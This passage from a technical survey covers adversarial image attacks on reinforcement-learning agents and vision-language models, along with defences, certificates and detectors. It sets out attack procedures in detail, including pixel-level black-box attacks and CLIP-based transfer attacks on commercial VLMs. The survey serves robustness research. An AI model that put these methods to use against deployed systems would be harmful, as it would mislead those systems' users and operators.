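The attacker in *Minimalistic Attacks* can query the policy but not read its parameters, and can change only one to ten pixels in selected frames. Each chosen pixel can take any whole value from 0 to 255, so the changes survive rounding but may be visible as bright or dark dots.

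Without gradients, the attacker needs another way to tell whether a candidate perturbation is getting closer to success. It maximises

D = (highest probability among the other actions) − (probability of the original action)

with both probabilities taken from the perturbed image. If D is positive, the agent has changed its action. The search uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of ten candidate pixel changes, combines and mutates them to make new ones, and repeats this until D is positive or the attacker has made 400 queries. Each query returns a probability for every action, which is more than an observer who only watches the agent play would learn.

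The attacker still chooses frames by a hand-made rule. It attacks when the entropy of the agent's action probabilities is below a threshold. The entropy is scaled so that 0 means the agent is certain of its action and 1 means all actions are equally likely. Like Lin and colleagues' rule, this one can miss a critical frame in which two actions are equally good.

The tests covered six Atari games and four training algorithms. When the attacker perturbed all frames with below-average entropy, changing one pixel cut the return in Breakout by more than half for all four agents. In Q*bert, changing two pixels reduced a DQN agent's return from 10,000 to zero. Changing four pixels defeated most agents almost completely. In Space Invaders, an A2C agent scored higher than a DQN agent when neither was attacked, but its score fell faster as the attacker changed more pixels. This result counts against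 Lin and colleagues' suggestion that stronger agents may be more robust.

With a stricter threshold, changing one pixel in each of about six frames reduced a DQN agent's return in Breakout from 224 to 13.7, the most extreme result. Episodes averaged 535 frames, so the attack altered about 1% of them. Breakout gives the player five lives, so this was little more than one frame per life. An agent trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), another algorithm that outputs action probabilities, lost much of its return only when the attacker altered 27 frames.

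The number of frames an attack needs depends heavily on the victim, as the difference between 6 and 27 within a single game shows, so a count from one agent can't serve as a general minimum. The six frames look even better than the two or three per life that Sun and colleagues needed with a stronger attacker, but they attacked a different agent, A3C.

Speed remains a problem, since 400 queries per decision at 15 decisions per second would mean 6,000 queries per second. Tekgul and Marchal object that attacks which try many versions of the same frame can't work on an agent in a changing environment. *Minimalistic Attacks* partly addresses this by starting the search from the pixels that had worked in the previous attacked frame. This usually made the search much faster, and on some frames the old perturbation worked without any search.

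### One perturbation for every frame

If a perturbation made for one frame often works on another, an attacker could compute a single one in advance and do no searching during play. Tekgul and Marchal developed this idea for white-box attackers. The attacker records one episode, copies the agent's network, and keeps only the frames where the agent's preferences among actions vary by at least the average amount. The attacker then tests the current perturbation on each of these frames. If the agent's action doesn't change, the attacker finds the smallest extra change that alters it, adds this to the perturbation, and trims the result to the allowed size. The attacker repeats this process until the perturbation works on a large enough share of the recorded frames.

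One version of the attack computes a different perturbation for each of the four positions in the agent's stack of screens. A screen's perturbation would have to change as the screen moves from the newest position to the oldest, so the attacker would have to alter screens the agent has already stored. The other version uses the same perturbation in all four positions, so the attacker can add it once as each screen arrives.

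They also adapted an earlier method that applies FGSM to an average of the gradients from several frames:

r = ε · sign( (1/k) Σ ∇ L(sᵢ) )

where the sum covers k frames and L is the loss on the agent's chosen action. The original method had to freeze the game in each new episode to compute r. Tekgul and Marchal compute it once from recorded play. Averaging can work only if the gradients of different frames point partly in the same direction, since otherwise they would cancel.

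They tested these attacks on three agents in Pong, Breakout and Freeway. With an L∞ budget of 0.01, or about 2.6 brightness levels, the attacks reduced the agents' return by up to 100%. Adding the perturbation took about 0.027 milliseconds, compared with about 1.8 for earlier attacks.

The perturbation stays on the screen throughout, so the attack rate is 100% and the attack isn't sparse. Selecting frames only improved the training data. An attacker could switch a stored perturbation on only at critical moments, but would then have to read the agent's observations again to recognise those moments.

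### Learning from recorded attacks

Most of these attackers choose each perturbation without taking earlier ones into account. He, Yu and colleagues argue in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that this makes them less effective. Their Advantage-based Adversarial Transformer (AAT) uses a transformer, a type of network designed for sequences, to produce each perturbation from recent states, actions and perturbations. It processes the last 5, 10 and 20 steps separately and combines the results.

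AAT learns from recordings of other attacks and doesn't have to experiment for itself. He and colleagues collected 40,000 episodes, divided equally among FGSM, Kos and Song's value-guided attack, Lin and colleagues' timed attack, a newer attack called EDGE, and random noise. From these they estimate the advantage A of each perturbation, meaning how much better it served the attacker than was usual in that state. They then shrink extreme estimates with

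Ã = A / (1 + λ|A|)

which can never exceed 1/λ in size. This keeps a few wildly optimistic estimates from dominating the training. During an attack, AAT predicts the highest advantage available in the current state and generates a perturbation to match it.

In theory, the best attacker can ignore the past if the agent is memoryless and the attacker sees the full state, because the attacker's problem is then an ordinary Markov decision process. But screens rarely show the full state, and a history may make a good attack easier to learn. Longer histories helped AAT in Hopper, where it reduced the average reward to 118 with windows of 5, 10 and 20 steps, but only to 583 with three windows of 5 steps.

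Breakout provides the clearest comparison with older attacks. The returns are averages over ten runs, and each range covers agents trained with DQN, A3C, TRPO and PPO:

| Attack | Frames perturbed | Return, white-box | Return, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 356–427 | 356–427 |
| FGSM | All | 34–41 | 118–130 |
| Kos and Song | Some | 31–39 | 88–95 |
| Lin and colleagues | Some | 44–58 | 68–70 |
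| PA-AD | All | 46–66 | 98–124 |
| AAT | All | 6–8 | 20–28 |

AAT did the most damage overall, although one other recent attack matched it on the DQN agent. He and colleagues give no attack rates for the two methods that perturb only some frames, so readers can't work out from the table how much damage each perturbed frame did. They write that these methods did less damage than FGSM with white-box access, yet Kos and Song's method did slightly more on three of the four agents. PA-AD did less damage than FGSM on all four agents with white-box access, but more on three of them with black-box access. Its weak white-box result is hard to reconcile with the strength its own paper reports, though different budgets, implementations or training times could explain it.

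AAT's perturbation budget in the Atari games is uncertain because He and colleagues limit the L2 norm to 1.5 but don't give the pixel scale. If pixels run from 0 to 1, this limit allows an average change of about 2.3 brightness levels per pixel, close to Tekgul and Marchal's budget. If they run from 0 to 255, it allows less than a hundredth of a level, which rounding to whole levels would erase.

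In white-box attacks on Pong, FGSM already drove all four agents below −19, close to the minimum score, which leaves little room for comparison with AAT. The black-box results separate the two methods more clearly. FGSM perturbations computed on a substitute left the agents with between 18 and 20 points, while AAT reduced them to between −16 and −19. Huang and colleagues had found that FGSM transferred much better, but they used substitutes with the same architecture as the target, unlike the substitutes here.

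The black-box results for Q*bert, Space Invaders and most of Seaquest are unreliable because nearly all the average returns are identical to the white-box ones. A separate table in the paper also contradicts them, giving a return of 599 for AAT's black-box attack on the DQN agent in Q*bert, where the main results give 51.

He and colleagues report that AAT takes 1.5 to 2.6 milliseconds per perturbation, about a third of the time their version of FGSM takes. But in their test of window lengths, they list 125 milliseconds for AAT's standard setting in Hopper. If this is also the time per perturbation, it would be too slow for attacking an Atari agent in live play.

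AAT's effectiveness also depends on the attacks it learns from. When He and colleagues trained it on recordings in which FGSM had cut the return by more than 80%, it reduced a DQN agent's score in Seaquest from 2,385 to 360. When they trained it on recordings of random perturbations, the score fell only to 2,326, so an attacker who starts without an effective attack would gain almost nothing from AAT in that game.

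## 2018 to 2026: training, certifying and monitoring policies against perturbation

A policy that withstands one attack may still fail against a better one, as agents that had resisted simpler methods did against PA-AD. The return measured under any attack is therefore an upper limit on what the agent would earn against the best attacker with the same budget. A certificate gives a lower limit, because it is a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget can push an action or a return past a stated point. The defences below try to raise one limit or the other.

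### Training on perturbed observations

The oldest defence is to attack the agent while it trains, as Kos and Song did when they retrained a Pong agent on FGSM perturbations. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues also began with trained agents in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Their attack raises the probability of the action with the lowest Q-value, whereas Huang and colleagues' attack only makes the best action less likely. Pattanaik and colleagues' attack tries steps of several lengths along the gradient, uses the Q-function to evaluate the action that each one produces, and keeps the most harmful step.

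The retrained agents outperformed ordinary agents trained for the same number of steps. But Pattanaik and colleagues tested them on altered physics, such as a heavier cart or a longer pole, rather than on perturbed observations. The tests therefore give evidence that this training helps an agent tolerate a changed environment, but little evidence about its resistance to an attacker.

Zhang and colleagues found that simple adversarial training on attacked observations often made agents worse. In Pong, a DQN agent trained with half its frames under attack scored 10.1 with no attacker present, compared with 21 for an ordinary agent. It still lost every point under PGD with an L∞ budget of 1/255, which changes each pixel by at most one brightness level. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot task, an ordinary PPO agent scored 3,168 with no attacker present, while one trained with half its steps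 under attack scored 174. The latter's score fell to 42 when it was attacked.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers the explanation that perturbations compound over an episode, so a strong attack can make the task effectively unsolvable and leave the agent with nothing to learn from, while the agent learns little from a weak one. Kos and Song may have avoided the problem with strong attacks because their agent could already play.

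The Hopper result is also weaker evidence against adversarial training than it looks, because it shows only that training against a poorly chosen attack fails. The PPO agents trained against an attack that searches for a false observation with a low estimated value, but Zhang and colleagues point out that such an observation can still trigger a good action in the true state. In Walker2d, the two-legged robot, that attack reduced an undefended agent's return only from 4,619 to 4,589, while a better attack reduced it to 914.

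### Keeping the policy's output steady

Zhang and colleagues proposed to train the policy so that its output hardly changes anywhere within the budget. They justify this with a bound on the discounted return an agent can lose to the best attacker:

largest loss from any state ≤ α · D, where α = 2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · Rmax

Rmax is the largest absolute reward from a single step. D is the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities on a true state and on any observation the attacker may substitute for it. This distance ranges from 0, when the probabilities are identical, to 1, when no action has a positive probability in both.

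The bound gives a reason to want steady outputs, but it is usually too loose to serve as a guarantee. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, α is about 19,800 times Rmax, but no two discounted returns can differ by more than 200 times Rmax. The bound is therefore informative only if D is below about 0.01. For a DQN, which always takes its top action, D is either 0 or 1, so the bound either guarantees no loss or gives no information.

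For a DQN, the method adds a penalty to the training loss for each state s:

max( max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a\* of [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*) ], −c )

Here a\* is the agent's preferred action on the true state, B(s) is the set of observations the attacker may show, and c is a small positive constant. The inner maximum is positive if some permitted observation would change the action. Training lowers this maximum until a\* leads every other action by at least c on every permitted observation.

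The inner maximum is hard to find. PGD can search for it but may miss the worst observation. The alternative is to compute limits that the network's outputs cannot pass. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, replaces each pixel with a range and carries the ranges through the network layer by layer. Suppose a unit computes 0.5x₁ − 0.3x₂, with x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between 0.11 and 0.27, and this range becomes an input to the next layer. The final ranges are valid but usually too wide, because the method lets every unit take its worst value at once even when no single image could cause that. Zhang and colleagues used convex relaxation, a related method that gives tighter ranges.

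They trained these state-adversarial DQN (SA-DQN) agents on four Atari games with a perturbation budget of 1/255. The agents kept essentially all of their return under PGD attacks in every game. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, they scored 30 with or without the attack, while an ordinary agent's score fell from 34 to 0 under attack.

The defence helped the simulated robots less evenly. Under the strongest of five attacks, the return of the Hopper agent trained with convex relaxation fell by two thirds, from 3,704 to 1,224, while an ordinary agent's fell to 733. For a simulated humanoid trained with the best version of the defence, return fell only from 6,624 to 6,074. The ordinary humanoid agent earned 5,271 without an attack, so robust training does not always lower returns when there is no attack.

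### Penalising only the changes that matter

SA-DQN's penalty ignores how much a change of action would cost. In Pong, where several joystick actions do the same thing, it forces the network to keep harmless choices apart. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, weight each possible change by its estimated cost. Their method, RADIAL-RL, minimises

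κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (adversarial loss)

where κ is between 0 and 1 and sets the balance between clean and attacked performance. For a DQN, the adversarial loss adds up, over the alternatives y to the action a that the agent took,

Qdiff · max( 0, upper limit of Q(y) − lower limit of Q(a) + ½ Qdiff )

Qdiff is the ordinary Q-value of *a* minus that of *y*, or zero if the difference is negative. The limits come from interval bound propagation.

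Suppose Q(a) is 2.0 with a lower limit of 1.6. One alternative has a Q-value of 1.9 and an upper limit of 2.3. Its range overlaps heavily with that of a, but switching to it would lower the Q-value by only 0.1, so it adds 0.1 × 0.75, or 0.075, to the loss. Another alternative has a Q-value of 0.5 and an upper limit of 1.7. Its range barely overlaps with that of a, but switching to it would lower the Q-value by 1.5, so it adds 1.5 × 0.85, or about 1.28. Training therefore works mainly on the second alternative, which is the one an attacker would want the agent to choose.

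Oikarinen and colleagues trained their agents with a budget of 1/255 and then attacked every frame with larger ones. The table gives average returns under PGD with ten steps:

| Game | Agent | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −20.9 |
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.8 |
| Pong | RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | DQN | 33.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
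| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 27.7 |
| Freeway | RADIAL-DQN | 33.2 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |

A defence can fail suddenly when perturbations exceed the size used in training. In Pong, SA-DQN won every point under perturbations of 3/255 but lost nearly every point at 5/255, a difference of two brightness levels. RADIAL-DQN withstood larger perturbations and took 17 hours to train, compared with 35 for SA-DQN on the same hardware.

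RADIAL reduced the clean return only slightly in these games but more elsewhere. On ProcGen, a benchmark that generates new game levels automatically, it reduced the clean return on training levels from 8.69 to 6.59 in Jumper and from 8.31 to 7.12 in CoinRun. In HalfCheetah, the running robot, the ordinary agent earned 5,566 without an attack and RADIAL earned 4,724. The ordinary agent also did better, by 5,179 to 4,480, under attacks with half the perturbation size used in training. RADIAL did better only at the full size, by 4,009 to 1,484, so whether it is worth using there depends on how strong an attacker the designer expects.

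The table also shows that the attack slightly raised RADIAL-DQN's return in Freeway, a sign that the test was weak. Untargeted PGD only tries to change the agent's action, and the new action may be better, as Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that an A3C agent without robust training won every point in Pong under PGD at 3/255.

They proposed a second measure, the greedy worst-case reward. At each step, a program finds the actions that the output limits cannot rule out, forces the agent to take the one the agent rates lowest, and lets the game continue. The undefended A3C agent, unbeaten under PGD, scored −21 on this measure at a perturbation size of only 1/255. Part of that gap may come from loose limits, since the limits are especially loose for networks not trained with them. The uncertainty about the agent's resistance is visible only when the two results are compared.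 The greedy measure is not a certificate, because the action the agent rates lowest may not be the one that most reduces its total reward.

### Testing the defences with a learned attacker

An agent can resist PGD because its actions are hard to change, yet still fail badly against an attacker that finds the few changes that lead to disaster later. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) tested for this weakness with PA-AD, the attacker that learns which mistakes to cause, and introduced WocaR-RL, a defence that accounts for these later consequences.

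WocaR-RL trains a second critic to estimate the return under the worst attack. For each recorded step, with reward r and next state s′, the critic learns to predict

r + γ · min over a in A(s′) of Q(s′, a)

where A(s′) contains every action that the output limits cannot rule out under a permitted perturbation. An ordinary DQN would use the maximum over all actions here. The policy then learns to prefer actions with a high worst-case value, for instance by keeping away from a place where one wrong move would be fatal.

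The method also trains the policy to keep its output steady, with more weight on states where the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values is large. Lin and colleagues' timing rule measured this gap only indirectly. In Pong, the weight was high when the ball was near the agent's paddle. An attacker could also use the weight to choose which frames to perturb.

MinBest is the paper's name for Huang and colleagues' approach. With a budget of 3/255 on every frame, the paper gives these returns:

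| Game | Agent | No attack | PGD | MinBest | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −9.7 | −19.0 |
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.6 | 18.7 |
| Pong | RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 19.5 | 13.2 |
| Pong | WocaR-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.8 | 19.7 |
| BankHeist | DQN | 1,308 | 0 | 119 | 102 |
| BankHeist | SA-DQN | 1,245 | 1,176 | 1,024 | 489 |
| BankHeist | RADIAL-DQN | 1,178 | 1,176 | 928 | 508 |
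| BankHeist | WocaR-DQN | 1,220 | 1,214 | 1,045 | 754 |

In BankHeist, SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN appeared almost immune when tested only with PGD, but PA-AD cut their returns by more than half with the same budget. WocaR-DQN kept 62% of its return, the best result in the table, but that is also an upper limit, since a stronger attack might lower it. PGD did more damage than PA-AD to the undefended DQN in both games.

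The paper's comparison of the defences is less certain than the damage it reports from PA-AD. Oikarinen and colleagues had reported clean and attacked returns of about 1,350 for RADIAL-DQN in BankHeist, well above the 1,178 and 1,176 in this paper. The paper also lists identical PGD results for SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN, including the standard deviation, which may be a copying error.

A designer can also alternate between training the agent and training its attacker, as in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* uses PA-AD as the attacker and reports that the resulting PPO agent was the most robust across several attacks among the agents tested.

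According to *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, learning the attacker doubles the number of samples needed, and a poorly trained attacker makes the agent look safer than it is. The paper's method, WocaR-RL, needs no attacker during training. It used half as many training steps as the alternating methods for three simulated robots and three quarters as many for a fourth, and its agents were often more robust. But its worst-case critic is a neural network whose output is only an estimate, so a high value does not prove that the agent is safe.

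### Certificates for single actions

The output bounds used in training can also certify an action after training. If the lower bound on the chosen action's Q-value is above the upper bound for every other action, no permitted perturbation can change the choice. Zhang and colleagues report that, with a perturbation budget of 1/255, this method certified 100% of SA-DQN's actions in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner.

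If every action in an episode is certified, the return is too, because the attacked episode is identical to the clean one. One uncertified action is enough to lose this guarantee, since changing it may lead the agent into states that nobody has checked. With 98.4% of actions certified, an attacker could still change up to 16 in 1,000, and the sparse attack on Breakout in *Minimalistic Attacks* needed to perturb only about 1% of the frames. A rate close to 100% is therefore much weaker protection than it sounds if the uncertified steps include critical ones.

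An agent with a low certification rate can still be robust. PGD did not lower the score of the RoadRunner agent that had 47.5% of its actions certified. In Pong, SA-DQN had 100% of its actions certified and RADIAL-DQN had 89.4%, but SA-DQN failed at a perturbation budget that RADIAL-DQN withstood. Some of the action changes that certification does not rule out are harmless, and RADIAL deliberately tolerates those.

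CARRL, which Lütjens, Everett and How published in 2019, uses the limits to choose the action. According to Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, it picks the action whose Q-value has the highest guaranteed minimum across every true state that could lie behind the observation. If action A has a Q-value of 2.0 with a guaranteed minimum of 0.5, and action B has a Q-value of 1.8 with a guaranteed minimum of 1.5, CARRL takes B. This needs no retraining. But the guarantee applies to the network's estimate of the return, and Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, object that it does not limit the reward the agent actually loses.

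CROP, a framework that Fan Wu and others proposed in 2021, certifies actions by adding random noise. As Li and colleagues describe it, the agent averages its Q-values over many noisy copies of the observation. These averages can't change abruptly, so the gap between the two highest determines how large a perturbation must be to reverse their order. CROP also certifies returns, either by gathering statistics from many noisy episodes or by searching systematically through the action changes a perturbation could cause. The search gives tighter limits but can become very large, because even two possible actions at each of 80 steps allow 2⁸⁰ sequences.

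### Certificates for a whole episode

Kumar and colleagues certify the return directly and allow individual actions to change. Their method, policy smoothing, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation during play. Suppose the agent reaches some result, such as winning a round of Pong, with probability p when nobody attacks. Under any attack with total budget B, it still does so with a probability of at least

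Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If p is 99%, the guaranteed chance of winning is 91% when B equals σ, 63% when B is twice σ, and 25% when it is three times σ. More noise strengthens the guarantee for a given p, but it also makes the game harder to see, which lowers p.

Similar formulas already existed for classifiers, but someone attacking an agent can see how the noise affected earlier steps and adapt the next perturbation accordingly. Kumar and colleagues proved that adapting gives no advantage in the worst case. The attacker can do no better than the bound for one who spends the whole budget on a single number in the first observation.

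The budget is the L2 norm of all the perturbations in the episode together:

√( ‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δₙ‖² ) ≤ B

An attacker may spread the perturbation budget evenly across frames or put all of it into one. Each frame's perturbation counts against the budget once, when the frame arrives, and stays the same while the frame remains in the agent's stack. This matches an attacker who controls the camera image but cannot rewrite the agent's memory.

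A certificate with a separate budget for each frame covers attacks on any number of frames, including sparse attacks on only a few, as long as the change to each frame stays within its budget. Suppose a round of Pong lasts 100 steps, each new frame has 84 by 84 pixels, and pixel values run from 0 to 1. Changing every pixel of one frame by one brightness level has an L2 norm of 0.33. A certificate with that budget per frame covers this change on five frames or on all 100, but it does not cover changing every pixel of a single frame by three levels.

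A total budget of 1 covers the three-level change, whose norm is 0.99, and a one-level change on up to nine frames. It doesn't cover a one-level change on all 100 frames, which has a norm of 3.3. To guarantee even a 50% chance of winning against the 100-frame attack, with p at 99%, σ would have to be about 1.4 times the full range of a pixel, and an agent could hardly play with that much noise. Policy smoothing therefore suits attacks that strongly perturb a few frames. The attacks in the two tables above alter every frame, so defending against them calls for a per-frame certificate.

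Kumar and colleagues tested the method on Pong, Freeway and two simple control tasks, and estimated each guarantee from 10,000 episodes. They attacked the undefended DQN agents only when the estimated loss in Q-value exceeded a threshold, to concentrate the budget on critical steps. In Pong and CartPole, the pole-balancing task, the undefended agents did worse under this attack than the smoothed agents were guaranteed to do under any attack of the same size.

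The smoothed agents also performed much better in tests than their certificates guaranteed. It was unclear from the results whether the certificates were too conservative or the attack on the smoothed agents was too weak.

The Pong result comes from a version that ends after one point, usually about 100 steps. The certificates did not scale to the full game. One likely reason is that the proof does not use the game's rules, so it has to allow for an environment in which one perturbation decides the whole episode. In Pong, a single mistake loses only one point in a game played to 21.

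Li and colleagues extended certificates of this kind from the average return to a measure that penalises unreliable results:

U = (1/β) · log E[ exp(β × return) ], with β below zero

An agent that always earns 10 has a U of 10. With β at −0.1, an agent that earns 0 or 20 with equal probability has the same average but a U of about 5.7. The method builds on ReCePS, a 2024 framework that turns the search for the worst attack into a convex optimisation problem, which a computer can solve reliably. The attack budget again covers the whole episode.

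In the reported tests, which covered standard control tasks and a problem of deciding when to replace a machine, agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher guaranteed returns than agents trained to maximize average return, particularly against large perturbation budgets. Beyond a certain point, more caution lowered the guarantee because the policies became too conservative to earn much. The certificates do not cover the L∞ norm, which most of the attacks on Atari agents use.

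### Filtering and detecting perturbed frames

Other defences modify the policy's input without retraining the policy. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a software library and benchmark for attacks and defences, lists several, including clipping pixel values, reducing image detail and averaging observations over several steps.

Averaging frames works much better against some attacks than others. Averaging four frames cuts a perturbation that appears in only one of them to a quarter of its size, but it would leave Tekgul and Marchal's stored perturbation unchanged, because that is the same on every frame. Averaging also blurs moving objects, which is a problem in Pong, where the agent needs to know exactly where the ball is.

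A detector is meant to recognise an attack so that the agent can ignore the frame or stop. Lin, whose earlier timed attack was designed to avoid detection, also worked on a detector in 2017. It uses visual foresight, in which a network predicts the current frame from earlier frames and actions. The detector compares the policy's action probabilities on the predicted frame with those on the received frame. If the probabilities differ too much, the agent can act on the predicted frame instead.

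A detector that predicts each frame from earlier ones should catch a sparse attack more easily than a continuous one. If the attacker perturbs one frame in twenty, the predictor works from clean frames and the altered one stands out, whereas perturbing every frame also corrupts the predictor's input. This weakens the argument that attacking rarely is the best way to stay hidden, at least when the defender has a good predictor. Even small prediction errors matter over many steps, though. At 15 decisions per second, a detector that wrongly rejects 1% of clean frames raises nine false alarms a minute.

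Defences should be tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. An attacker who knows the detector can add its score to the loss and search for a perturbation that changes the action without raising the alarm, or alter earlier frames so that the prediction is also wrong. A detection rate measured on FGSM perturbations doesn't show how well the detector would work against this attacker. Oikarinen and colleagues cite 2020 work in which Tramèr and others used more advanced attacks to break 13 published defences for classifiers.

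### Changes outside the budget

In 2021 Ezgi Korkmaz reported that adversarially trained policies were more sensitive than ordinary ones to smooth, low-frequency patterns. She later argued that ordinary training can produce the more robust policies when robustness also covers changes such as altered brightness, blur or rotation. A training method that protects against every change of one brightness level per pixel is not guaranteed to protect against a slight camera tilt, which changes many pixels by much more.

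Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that resistance to norm-bounded perturbations is one specific kind of robustness. They warn that terms such as "certified defense" may mislead non-experts, and suggest extending their method to changes in brightness and contrast. Their ProcGen results are some evidence against the view that robust training makes policies generally more fragile. On unseen levels with no attack, agents trained with RADIAL matched ordinarily trained agents in two games and scored slightly lower in the third (3.85 against 4.22). Pattanaik and colleagues' agents likewise coped better with altered physics, such as heavier carts. But these results do not directly answer Korkmaz's objection, which concerns changes such as a tilted camera rather than new levels or altered physics.

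Newer defences still mostly work within a norm budget. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) uses a network architecture whose outputs cannot change by more than a fixed multiple of the largest pixel change. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes several other defences, including CAR-DQN and GRAD. CAR-DQN improves robustness further and has a theory of the optimal robust policy, but it requires a lot of computation. The theory must exclude cases like the earlier two-state example, where no policy is best in both states. GRAD treats the agent and attacker as players in a game and addresses attacks whose perturbations depend on one another across time steps.

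*RoAd-RL* concludes that no universally effective defence has emerged. It notes that adversarial training, still among the most widely used defences, takes a lot of computation and may not protect an agent against attacks it did not encounter in training.

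## 2022 to 2026: general vision-language models and video question answering

The earlier visual question answering models MCB and N2NMN could only choose an answer from a fixed list. From 2022, beginning with models such as Flamingo, question answering became one of many tasks for general vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text. The same model can also write captions, read signs and follow instructions.

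Most VLMs consist of an image encoder, a language model and a small network that connects them. The encoder turns the image into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the whole image and its parts. The connecting network converts these into a form the language model can process. The language model then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

Developers often take a VLM's encoder from CLIP, a public model trained on captioned images so that a picture and its caption receive similar embeddings. An attacker who can't inspect a VLM can therefore download an encoder that resembles the one inside it and use that to compute perturbations. Xu and colleagues had already seen attacks transfer between two models that shared a pre-trained network, and CLIP gives attackers the same opportunity across many more models.

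Other changes made attacks harder. Free-form answers complicate the attacker's goal, because differently worded answers, such as "no" and "there isn't one", can mean the same thing. Many of the strongest models are also available only through an interface that takes an image and a question and returns text, so the attacker gets no gradients and can't control how the service resizes or compresses the image.

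Researchers soon found that VLMs, like earlier models, were vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Schlarmann and Hein's *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2023) used tiny perturbations to change the captions written by OpenFlamingo, an open model. The same year, Zhao and others showed that perturbations computed on public encoders could mislead other VLMs. *VQAttack* (2024) used public pre-trained models to attack visual question answering models built from them.

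### Attacking the likelihood of the answer

A white-box attacker can work on the answer directly. For an image x, a question q and an answer made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the loss is

L(x) = −[ log p(y₁ | x, q) + log p(y₂ | x, q, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, q, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) ]

If the model gives the two tokens of a correct answer probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, for example, L is 0.33. If a perturbation lowers the first probability to 0.1, L rises to 2.4. The attack applies PGD to this loss:

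1. The attacker gives the model the image, the question and the correct answer, and records the probability of each answer token.
2. The attacker computes L and its gradient with respect to the pixels, going back through the language model, the connecting network and the encoder.
3. The attacker takes one PGD step in the direction that raises L.
4. After many repetitions, the attacker asks the question again without supplying the answer.

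A targeted attack instead lowers the loss on a chosen false answer. Both targeted and untargeted attacks compute the loss on one exact wording of an answer. A model that no longer writes "no" may still write "there isn't one", so these attacks work best on questions with short answers.

Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, ran the untargeted version on LLaVA-type models, a widely used open design. They used 1,000 examples from VQA v2, a later version of the VQA dataset that pairs questions with similar images whose answers differ, to make guessing from the wording less effective. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, FGSM reduced one model's accuracy from 73.9% to 57.9%. PGD with 100 steps reduced it to 31.7%, and Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size, reduced it to 27.6%. Testing with FGSM alone would have missed about two thirds of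 the accuracy loss that Auto-PGD caused.

A larger language model didn't solve the problem. Under Auto-PGD, a model with 13 billion parameters scored 33.6% and one with 7 billion scored 26.7%, but the larger model had also scored about five points higher before the attack, and it captioned perturbed photographs worse than the smaller one did. Adding a second encoder didn't help much either. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues perturbed only the input to one encoder, DINOv2, and gave the other, CLIP, the clean picture, accuracy still fell from about 74% to 30%.

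### Attacking the encoder's embedding

An attacker can instead change only the embedding, ignoring the question and the language model. *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports tests of such attacks on the main object in a photograph. In the stronger of two PGD tests, the encoder's accuracy in recognising the object fell from 89.2% to 6.6%, but LLaVA's accuracy on VQA v2 fell only from 78.4% to 51.2%. Accuracy fell less when the question concerned something other than the attacked object, so an embedding can evidently lose the identity of one object and still keep much of the information about the rest of the scene.

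Newer attacks try to replace the whole scene. The attacker picks a target image and perturbs the original until its embedding resembles the target's. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, do this with three public CLIP models:

1. A language model writes five captions for the original image and five for the target.
2. At each of 300 steps, the attacker makes ten randomly cropped and resized versions of the perturbed image and of the target.
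3. The attacker runs them through the three CLIP models, randomly switching off a small part of each network.
4. The attacker scores how closely each perturbed version matches the target, and adjusts the pixels to raise the average score and reduce its variation across crops and models.
5. The attacker trims the perturbation to the budget and, after the last step, sends the image to a model that played no part in the computation.

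In simplified form, the score for one crop and one CLIP model is

S = sim(f(x + δ), f(x′)) + α [ sim(f(x + δ), g(c′)) − sim(f(x + δ), g(c)) ]

Here f and g are CLIP's image and text encoders, x is the original image with caption c, and x′ is the target image with caption c′. The function sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The weight α sets how much the captions contribute to the score. Nie and colleagues average the score over several of the encoder's last layers, whereas earlier attacks used only the final layer.

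The cropping and switching-off are meant to improve transfer. A perturbation that works under many conditions is more likely to work on an unknown encoder than one that works on only one crop in one network, which probably exploits a quirk of that network. The computation takes about four minutes per image on a single graphics card, which is not a problem when the attacker can prepare the image in advance.

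### Questions put to commercial models

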